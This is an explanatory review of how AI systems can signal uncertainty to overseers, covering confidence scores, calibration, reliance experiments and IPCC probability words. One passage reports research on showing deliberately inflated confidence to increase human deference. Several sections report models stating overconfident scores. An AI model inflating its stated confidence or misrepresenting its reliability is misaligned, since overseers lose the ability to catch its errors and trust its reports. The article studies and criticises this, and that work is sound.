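# Confidence Scores, Hedges, Flags and Questions: How AI Systems Can Tell Their Overseers They Are Unsure

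## The formats, and how their effects are measured

Uncertainty communication is the practice of showing the people who use or supervise an AI system how far they can rely on a particular output. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose. An AI agent, a model that takes actions such as editing files or changing bookings, can carry out the wrong task as smoothly as the right one. To make doubt visible, designers can have the system attach a percentage or a coarse label such as "low confidence" to its answer, put the doubt into words, mark the uncertain part, or stop and ask a question.

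An overseer is a person who must accept, reject, correct or direct an AI system's work. For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it, and that they stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it ("automation bias"), according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These duties apply to the systems in the Act's Annex III from December 2, 2027, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

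An overseer who knows the subject can often catch a mistake from the content alone. Most people cannot do that outside their own field, so they rely on other cues. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, cite evidence that people without expertise in a topic are worse at judging how much others know about it. Such people may therefore be swayed by surface features of an answer, including its length. The absence of a hedge is another cue, and a non-expert is likely to take an answer with no signal of doubt as confident. Models tend to leave hedges out, possibly because the people whose ratings shape their training prefer answers without them.

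### Two kinds of doubt

An AI system can be unsure whether its answer is correct, or unsure about what the person wants or knows but hasn't said. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice to give before moving out, and the system answers two months. It may have misread the contract, which is the first kind of uncertainty. It may also not know whether the tenant is on a first contract, which requires two months' notice with this landlord, or a renewal, which requires only one. That is the second kind, because the tenant knows which contract applies but didn't mention it.

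*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) calls the latter kind of doubt underspecification. Its example is a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has no single answer until the system knows the country. It cites a finding that ambiguities like this affect 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. More training does not remove the problem, since it arises when a user leaves something out. Underspecification also fits badly into statisticians' usual division between doubt that more data would reduce and doubt that nothing would, because the tenant's missing fact can't be computed but is easy to get if the system can ask. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also distinguishes incomplete instructions from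 gaps in the model's knowledge.

A company's own guidance for its models has made a similar separation. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) paired the risk of mistaking the user's goals with clarifying questions, and the risk of errors in execution with, among other things, expressing uncertainty. (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization of that document around five values in October 2026.)

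The two doubts end up mixed together in a single number. Kirchhof and colleagues write the probability of an output as an average: its probability under each task the user might have in mind, weighted by how likely that task is. The same arithmetic works for the tenant's contract. Say the system puts the chance of a first contract at 70%, and is 95% sure of its reading of the terms whichever contract applies. If the contract is a renewal, "two months" has only a 5% chance of being right. Then

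P(two months) = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68.

As a summary, 68% is accurate. But nothing in it reveals that one word from the tenant would raise the confidence to 95%, in "two months" if the contract is a first one and in "one month" if it is a renewal. The remaining 5% is doubt about the reading of the terms, and no reply from the tenant touches it. A number can express doubt about correctness. It can register a missing fact only as a lower figure, and it takes an answer from the person to supply the fact. (Sometimes the person does not know either, as Kirchhof and colleagues note.)

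### One uncertain answer in five formats

Here is the same answer about notice as the tenant would see it in each format. Bold type represents whatever highlighting the interface uses.

| Format | What the tenant sees |
|---|---|
| Confidence score | Your notice period is two months (68% confident). |
| Band | Your notice period is two months (medium confidence). |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but I think your notice period is two months. |
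| Flag | Your notice period is **two months**. |
| Clarifying question | Is this your first contract with this landlord, or a renewal? |

A confidence score is the system's numerical estimate of the chance that an output is correct. A band such as "medium" is easier to read but less precise, and the reader has to know or guess what range it covers. A hedge such as "probably" leaves more to guesswork, because the reader has to supply the number. A flag shows where the doubt lies, which helps a good deal in a ten-page contract summary but hardly at all in a six-word sentence, and a plain highlight doesn't show how much doubt there is.

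Unlike the other formats in the table, a clarifying question contains no answer to accept or reject, and it brings the missing fact into the conversation. Answering it takes the tenant's time, so it is worth asking only where the reply could change the outcome by enough to justify the interruption. A permission prompt, which asks a user to approve an action before an agent takes it, looks similar, but it appears by rule, whether or not the system is unsure.

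Formats can also be mixed. Kirchhof and colleagues favor answers that lay out the competing possibilities, the reason for the doubt and what would resolve it. A tenant might be told that the answer is two months for a first contract and one month for a renewal. This spares the tenant a question and still shows which fact the answer depends on. Such answers get unwieldy when several facts are missing, and Kirchhof and colleagues warn against long answers that try to cover every case.

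### Calibration, and telling right from wrong

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct. If a system gives 100 answers at 80% confidence each and about 80 are correct, its scores are calibrated at that level; if only 55 are correct, it is overconfident. To measure calibration across all scores, researchers group the answers by score, compare each group's average score with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is ideally zero.

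Calibration describes a batch of answers, but an overseer has to decide about one answer at a time. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a system that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper makes the same complaint about a model that hedges everything.

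The constant 80% score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A second system, also right on 80 answers out of 100, gives 50 answers a score of 98%, and 49 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 62%, and 31 of those are right. Both groups are calibrated. An overseer with time to check 50 answers would check the lower group and find 19 of the 20 errors. With the constant 80%, the overseer would have to choose 50 answers at random and would find about 10 errors.

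The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores give about 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The second system's AUROC of 0.78 is ordinary. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated the effect of having a model stay silent when unsure. At an AUROC of 0.71, a model that starts out wrong on 25% of questions must withhold 52% of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. This loss of right answers is a large part of the case for showing doubt instead of suppressing doubtful answers.

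Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An overseer of the recent agents would see percentages that are more accurate on average but no more useful for picking out failures on the open-ended tasks.

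Scores that discriminate well but are badly calibrated are still useful for routing. A company can let the most confident half of the outputs through and send the rest to a person, because this depends only on the order of the scores. A tenant looking at a single answer has no other scores to compare it with, so a badly calibrated score can mislead them.

### Where the scores come from

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) distinguishes three sources of confidence scores. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments, so developers can use the probability it gave its chosen answer as the score. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, typically from 0 to 100. Or they can ask the same question many times and use the share of replies that give an answer as its score. If seven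 replies in ten are "two months", the score is 70%.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for estimating confidence, 16 of which need access to the model's internals and so work only with openly available models. Steyvers and Peters report that scores taken from word probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence a model states when asked. Stated confidence is the easiest of the three sources to obtain and the most likely to reach an ordinary user.

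Agreement among repeated replies measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. The replies may also disagree because the question was ambiguous, so a low agreement score may reflect what the user left out.

### Measuring what people do with the signal

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behavior, measured by whether a person follows the AI's output. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Accepting an incorrect output is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments and argue that neither high trust nor frequent agreement with the AI shows that people relied on it appropriately.

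Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, to two overseers.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, in total | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Accepts right answers | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Accepts wrong answers (overreliance) | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Rejects right answers (underreliance) | 16 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 92 |

A accepts 80% of the answers whether they are right or wrong, which is no better than choosing at random. B accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Both accept 80 answers from a system that is right 80% of the time, so both look well matched to it when only overall agreement is measured. A format that turned A into B would be a great success, but a study that reported only the agreement rate would find no effect. Eight of the 22 experiments reported agreement rates, and eight reported how often people switched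 to the AI's answer, which has the same weakness.

A person who accepts a right answer from an AI may have believed it already, so 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance is visible only when the person's first answer and the advice differ. In those cases, researchers count how often people who were right switched to wrong advice, and how often people who were wrong kept their answer despite right advice. The simpler counts in the table may be a better measure for someone who has no first answer, such as a tenant with no idea of the notice period.

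The choice of definition also changes what a percentage means. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reported 1.7% overreliance and 3.9% underreliance. The 1.7% is the share of initially correct answers that teams abandoned because of the AI. It excludes cases where a team began with a wrong answer and kept it because the AI agreed, which the simpler definition would count as overreliance. The overreliance rate rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

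Besides accepting or rejecting an output, a person can verify it, which is often the best response for a non-expert. Verification means checking the output against something other than the system's own word, such as a source or a search. The tenant verifies the answer by opening the contract, not by asking the system whether it is sure. Checks take time and most answers may be right, so more checking is not always better. It is more useful to compare how often people check wrong answers with how often they check right ones.

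### The open question

In a research agenda appended to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues ask, "What representations of agent uncertainty are interpretable and actionable for non-expert users?" Their candidates are numeric probabilities, categories such as high, medium and low confidence, and behavioral signals such as asking a clarifying question or presenting alternatives. They call for user studies across different tasks and populations, and warn that the confidence an agent states in words may mislead people because it is still often badly calibrated.

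Kirchhof and colleagues expect a person to decide better with a written account of the possibilities than with "a mere number", which people may trust blindly once it is high enough. They would keep numbers for automated systems that need a threshold. This is reasonable, but they offer little evidence for it beyond user testimonies from an earlier study.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited laypeople or crowd workers. They count this as a limitation, but it is closer to a strength for a question about non-experts. The studies' realism is a greater worry, because seven of them simulated the AI and crowd workers have little to lose from a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis's table of common interventions includes only one study of showing the AI's uncertainty, and it lists this intervention with those that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

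## A percentage beside each recommendation

An AI adviser can recommend an answer, show a confidence score next to it and leave the decision to the person. This should help more when the scores are better. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this by giving the same people good scores on some questions and bad ones on others.

### The logic-puzzle experiment

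The 184 participants, with an average age of 29, solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone and rated their confidence. Then they saw the AI's answer with a statement that the system was "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident, and they could keep or change their answer. Last, they rated the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 4. The researchers used confidence bands instead of percentages because people disagree about whether a figure like 75% is high.

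The researchers scripted the advice instead of using a real AI, and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. That was still much better than the results of people in a pilot study, who had solved only about 26%.

On eight puzzles, which the paper calls calibrated, right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence. On seven miscalibrated puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the other five the advice came with moderate confidence, which made the AI more believable. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between people's first and final answers on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23). On the miscalibrated ones it rose by 2 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

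The bad labels led people both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. To measure overreliance, the study took the cases where people had started with a right answer and the AI was wrong, and compared how often they gave up their answer with how often they kept it. This odds ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice carried low confidence and 0.46 when it carried high confidence. To measure underreliance, it took the cases where people had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, and compared how often they rejected the advice with how often they took it. That ratio was 0.54 with high confidence and 6.29 with low confidence, which means that people who saw a "slightly confident" label rejected right advice about six times as often as they took it.

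People rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 against 2.09. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed, without being told, when confidence did not match correctness. They may be right, but anyone who had solved a puzzle could see that confident wrong advice was useless, and this alone could produce a difference of 0.12. The label itself made about five times as much difference. People rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87.

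The study measured the 20-point gain using a stricter meaning of "calibrated" than usual. With ordinary calibrated scores, some of the answers at 90% are wrong. In the study's calibrated group, high-confidence answers were always right and low-confidence answers were always wrong, which is perfect discrimination. No participant saw only such advice; each saw a mixture in which the high and low labels were accurate 8 times out of 15. If the 20-point and 2-point gains carried over unchanged to an adviser whose labels were accurate 80% of the time, the average gain would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2, or about 16 points.

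Every piece of advice in the study had a label, so we can't tell whether people would have done better or worse without one. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the result.

### Why an earlier experiment found no gain

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had run the comparison that the puzzle study lacks. They asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Only half the participants saw a confidence score, which was how often the model's predictions were correct on similar individuals, such as 8 times out of 10. The score came from a real model, and the researchers had checked that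 it was well calibrated.

After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more. They predicted first, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Without scores, they switched to the model's prediction at about the same rate whether its confidence was high or low. With scores, they switched more often when its confidence was above 80%, and there were signs that they switched less when it was below 60%. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, and it is what the designers of confidence scores hope for. But the final decisions were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

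The explanation is that people and the model did worst on the same cases. Overall, people were right on 65% of the cases and the model on 75%. Suppose that on the cases the model is least sure of, it is right 55% of the time and the person 52%. If a low score leads the person to keep their own answer, accuracy doesn't improve, because their answer is no more likely to be right. When the model is 95% sure, the person usually agrees with it already, so a high score changes few decisions. A low score is a useful warning only if the person has something better to rely on, such as knowledge the model lacks or a source to check.

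Zhang and colleagues tried to supply such knowledge. For half the participants, they removed marital status, the most informative fact, from the model's data and told these participants that they had information the model lacked. This did not significantly change how often people relied on the model or how much the scores helped, perhaps because the reduced model was almost as accurate as the full one. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain.

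Several differences could explain why the puzzle study's result looks so much better. Its researchers assigned the labels by looking at the answer key, so a low label could expose an error on a puzzle that looked easy, while the census model's scores largely repeated what people could already tell about a case's difficulty. The puzzle solvers also had more room to improve, since people who solve a quarter of the puzzles gain a lot from any right answer they accept. Finally, the two studies measured different gains. Fregosi and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the advice, so their 20 points include the value of the advice itself. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the score by comparing advice with and without it, which is a stricter test and closer to the choice a designer faces.

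### Do people notice bad scores?

People could discount an adviser's scores if they could tell it was overconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can tell in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, which reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the AI, whose answers were again scripted, was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group, which made it underconfident, calibrated or overconfident.

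In the first experiment, participants worked through ten practice photos without feedback, said whether they thought the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, and then worked through 30 more. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one identified the problem, fewer than the one in three expected from random guessing. Most people thought the scores were about right.

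In the second experiment, the researchers told participants at the start which kind of AI they had, explained the term, and gave feedback during the ten practice photos. About three quarters of participants then identified the miscalibration correctly. The table shows the results for the 30 photos that followed.

| AI's average score (true accuracy 70%) | Identified the miscalibration | Switched to wrong advice | Switched to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
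|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | | | | |
| 60% | 29% | 30% | 17% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | – | 28% | 27% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26% | 41% | 27% | 7.2 points |
| **Warning and feedback** | | | | |
| 60% | 76% | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | – | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 74% | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |

(The rates for right advice look low, presumably because someone who already agreed with the AI had nothing to switch.)

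Without a warning, people lost around 40% of the benefit of the advice when the average score was off by ten points. With the warning, people using the overconfident AI took less of the wrong advice but also less of the right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People using the underconfident AI should have responded to the warning by accepting more advice, but they did not accept significantly more. Trust in the AI's predictions fell in both cases, although its accuracy had not changed. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the AI as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

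The warning may also have been too vague to use. It gave the direction of the error but not its size, so a person who learned that 80% was too high still had to guess whether it meant 75% or 55%. Its example of an overconfident AI was one that was 90% confident but right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

With more practice, people can learn what an AI's confidence scores mean. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw a one-second animation of colored dots, the AI's judgment of which color had the most, and its confidence. They then said whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. Each color had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only clue. Over 50 trials, people with an overconfident AI went from 55% correct in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. People with an underconfident AI went from 62% to 88%, about the same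 as those with ordinary scores.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a small model. It works in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as the probability nears 100%. If the AI reports confidence c, the person takes its real chance of being right to be v, where

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to differences in its scores. After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome, counted as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts b and w by a fraction of the difference. With the overconfident AI, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. In the formula, those averages imply that participants read a reported 60% as about 70% at first and about a third by the end. Confident mistakes lowered their general trust especially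 quickly.

A fourth group had an AI whose scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong. In this group, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of those who failed ended up ignoring the scores. People seem able to correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low, but they find it much harder to give up the assumption that higher confidence means the AI is more likely to be right.

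This is encouraging, but the conditions were very favorable. The scores separated right from wrong so well that a perfect observer could have reached 97%, far beyond what the published figures for real models would allow. Feedback was also instant and always correct, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a notice period may learn only months later, if ever, that the answer was wrong, and by then may be using a different model with a different bias.

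### The case for overconfident advice

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue that calibrated scores are not necessarily the best to show. People don't use probabilities the way a statistician would, and in their experiments participants left their answer unchanged about half the time after seeing advice. They reason that if people give good advice too little weight, a system that exaggerates its confidence could bring them closer to the right weight.

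To test this, they first collected several thousand responses to advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. From these data they trained a neural network to predict whether a person would react to a piece of advice and by how much. They then searched for the distortion of the scores that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. It had the form

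shown log odds = α × true log odds + β,

with the true log odds measured for the recommended answer, so the recommendation itself never changed. To see the effect, take α = 1 and β = 1 (not the fitted values): a true 60% appears as 80%, and even a coin toss appears as 73%.

New participants then received either the original scores or the exaggerated ones. Among people in the United States, the exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. People in Britain, who did only the paintings and the cities, had final accuracy 5.2 points higher with the exaggerated scores than with the original ones. The gain was 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 points on the cities.

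The method worked because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. It was right on about 90% of the paintings, compared with 64% for unaided participants, and on 78% of the income questions, compared with 70%. Under those conditions, almost anything that makes people accept more advice raises their accuracy, even if they also accept more wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues had made the same point about an earlier study in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time.

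Fregosi and colleagues reply that exaggerating confidence may be a useful nudge in simple settings but is dangerous in demanding or high-stakes ones, where it makes people follow confident errors. Their own data support this only weakly, because the bad labels in the puzzle study reversed the order of the confidence scores, which nobody recommends. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised all the scores but kept their order, so advice with higher true confidence was still shown with higher confidence.

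The city-photo experiments of Li and colleagues are a better test, because their overconfident AI simply gave higher confidence scores on average. It was only about five points more accurate than the people it advised, and its overconfidence reduced their gain from 11.9 points to 7.2. Whether exaggeration helps therefore depends on how much better the AI is than the particular person on the particular question, which a developer rarely knows. Any benefit may also fade, since participants in the dot experiment learned to discount inflated scores within 50 trials when they had feedback.

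Exaggerated scores are also a problem if the person is meant to oversee the AI, because they raise accuracy by getting the person to defer more, including when the AI is wrong and the person could have caught the mistake. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a company with a stake in the decision could use the same technique against the user's interests.

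### How well current models' scores match their results

In most of these experiments, the researchers invented or adjusted the scores. Results vary a good deal in recent tests of the confidence real models state when asked, partly because the tasks are so different.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options and honestly saying 25% earns 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both reached 0.103, level with a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than honest guessing. One of those was the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, so a new model is no guarantee of good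 scores. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, which makes it a verdict on both together.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested later models in September on 41 questions that required combining facts from financial documents. Each model answered every question three times. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stated a confidence of 90% or more for all 123 of its answers, averaging 98%, but only 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated: its answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right. With irrelevant documents mixed in, it became slightly overconfident, with 93.5% confidence against 88.9% accuracy. These gaps are somewhat uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their wording, which makes models look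 more overconfident than they are. Grading errors don't affect the stated scores, though, and GPT-5.6's were all so high that a person has little hope of using them to choose which answers to check.

Stated confidence can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to judge a writer's age from the text. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a score depended more on which model was asked than on whether its answer was right. However, this was one narrow and unusual task.

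The largest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, and estimate its chance on each. It gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on the 87 problems in the main analysis, but solved 9, or 10.3%. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the average forecast was six times too high. The ranking of the scores was still informative (AUROC 0.714), and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer, and selecting problems by the model's own high ratings naturally favors those it has overrated.

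None of these figures shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Tests of that take the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measure the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. A model can guess every time and still be well calibrated if it gives its guesses low confidence scores. ConfidenceBench, for example, includes questions that only someone who was there could answer, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models typically guessed one of the options and reported 25% confidence. Conversely, a model that declines most of the questions it can't answer may give 98% confidence to its few wrong answers. In Sánchez's test, no model declined a question, and declining earned no credit, yet Fable 5's confidence scores were far closer to its results than GPT-5.6's were.

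## Probability words and ranges in climate reports

Fregosi and colleagues labeled their advice with words because people disagree about whether 75% is high. People also disagree about what probability words mean, and some of the best evidence of the extent of this disagreement comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, gives words such as "likely" fixed numerical meanings, and psychologists have asked thousands of readers what they think those words mean.

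### The panel's scale

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". In conversation, someone who says "likely" usually means that they wouldn't go as far as "very likely". When authors know enough, the preferred practice under the guidance is to give a range such as 90–95% instead of these words.

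The panel rates confidence on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how well it agrees. It does not intend these labels to be read as probabilities, whereas "high confidence" from an AI system usually does refer to a probability. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes that the IPCC still followed the 2010 guidance in its sixth assessment, despite critics' complaints that authors had applied it inconsistently in the fifth.

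### What readers think the words mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested an earlier version of the scale on 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report, such as one calling it very likely that heat waves will become more frequent. For each sentence, they used a slider to show the probability they thought the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

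One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the panel's table at any time by clicking a button. A third saw the official range printed beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range, 5 or 10 points wide, within the official one.

In the first group, only 3% of people gave a lowest and highest value for "very likely" that both fell within the official range. Access to the table raised this to 6%. That test is strict, since a lowest value of 88% fails it, but a quarter of participants also gave a best estimate below 70%, which is hard to reconcile with any plausible intended meaning. The next table gives the median best estimates, with the first two groups combined in one column and the last two in the other.

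| Term | Official range | No range beside the word | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the ranges, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same number, and 64% of people put some of the words in the wrong order. Printing the ranges cut that share to 50% and lowered the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%.

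That is a useful gain, but the median for "very unlikely" was still 17%, which is odd because the text beside it gave a figure below 10%. Double negatives in some sentences may have confused people, such as one calling it very unlikely that heat waves will *not* become more frequent. But not all the sentences that used the same word had a second negative, and the researchers found no systematic differences between them.

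A much larger study found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences, either with the panel's table or with the range beside each word. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside the word brought more estimates within it, but most still fell outside. The share within the range rose from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". It rose less for the milder words, from 38% to 48% for "likely" and from 37% to 43% for "unlikely".

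The scale itself may cause part of the pull toward the middle. An estimate of a 95% probability can be at most five points too high but can be far too low, so disagreement alone lowers the average. The official ranges are also more extreme than ordinary usage. Budescu describes a further analysis in which researchers asked people what the four words mean in daily life and used the American answers to set new boundaries. Under these boundaries, about 40% of Australian and British readers' estimates fell within the right range, compared with 26% under the official definitions. Changing only the definitions raised this share about as much as printing the ranges did.

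The differences between people are harder to remove. In the 2009 experiment, each person interpreted a given word similarly from one sentence to the next, and neither age, sex nor attitudes to climate change explained why people differed. Everyone seems to have their own meaning for "likely" and to assume that others share it, which Budescu and colleagues call an "illusion of communication". This illusion is particularly dangerous for an AI system's overseer, who has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

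### Numbers in weather forecasts

The climate experiments measured what people understood, but overseers also have to make decisions. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* describes three experiments by Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 120 trials, they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. Some participants saw only a temperature, while others also saw a measure of its uncertainty, a recommendation, or both.

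A probability helps the manager decide whether to salt the roads. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads costs $5,000. If the chance of a freeze is p, leaving the roads untreated costs p × $5,000 on average, so salting is cheaper whenever p is above 20%. The manager can't tell from a forecast of 34°F whether the chance is 10% or 40%, and those call for opposite decisions. If the forecast instead gives a 30% chance of freezing, the manager knows that salting is cheaper.

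People made better decisions when given numerical uncertainty than when given a single temperature, according to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, a dissertation that Joslyn supervised, reports the same result across several weather and climate tasks, though the best way to express the uncertainty varied with the situation. This is good evidence against the worry that non-experts can't use probabilities, or that admitting doubt only makes them reluctant to act.

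This result does not show that numbers work better than words, because the comparison was with forecasts that expressed no uncertainty. The task also suited probabilities unusually well. The manager knew what each mistake would cost and faced the same choice 120 times, so acting on the probabilities gave good results overall. Probabilities are harder to use for a tenant who gets one answer about a notice period.

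### Why keep the words?

Although people read probability words badly, most prefer to express uncertainty in words, which seem more natural to them. They avoid exact figures partly because these can suggest precision that nobody has. Budescu and colleagues add that vague words let scientists who disagree about the exact probability sign the same statement. An AI system's figures can also suggest false precision. Its "68%" may come from a method that would have given 60% or 75% if the user had phrased the question slightly differently, and the user can't tell this from the figure.

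Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers often disagree about what a probability word means far more than the report's authors disagreed about the probability. If so, the word makes the science look less settled than it is. They recommend printing a range with the word and making the range as wide as the evidence requires. One finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". The word gives the reader the gist, and the range fixes its meaning without implying an exact figure. People in the 2009 experiment did notice how wide the ranges were, as the gap between their lowest and highest values for "very likely" was 11 points with the narrow ranges and 23 with the official ones.

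This seems to me the most sensible format for a report that has to serve many kinds of reader, but neither experiment had a group that saw the range without the word, so they can't show that the word helps anyone understand. The case for keeping the word therefore rests on what people prefer. The word may even do harm, if it is the reason readers who see "very unlikely (less than 10%)" answer 17%.

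### Do language models use the words as people do?

Language models learned words like "likely" from human writing, so they might well have picked up the usual meanings. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the probability conveyed by each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model answered ten times per expression, and the researchers compared the averages with human readings pooled from 20 earlier studies.

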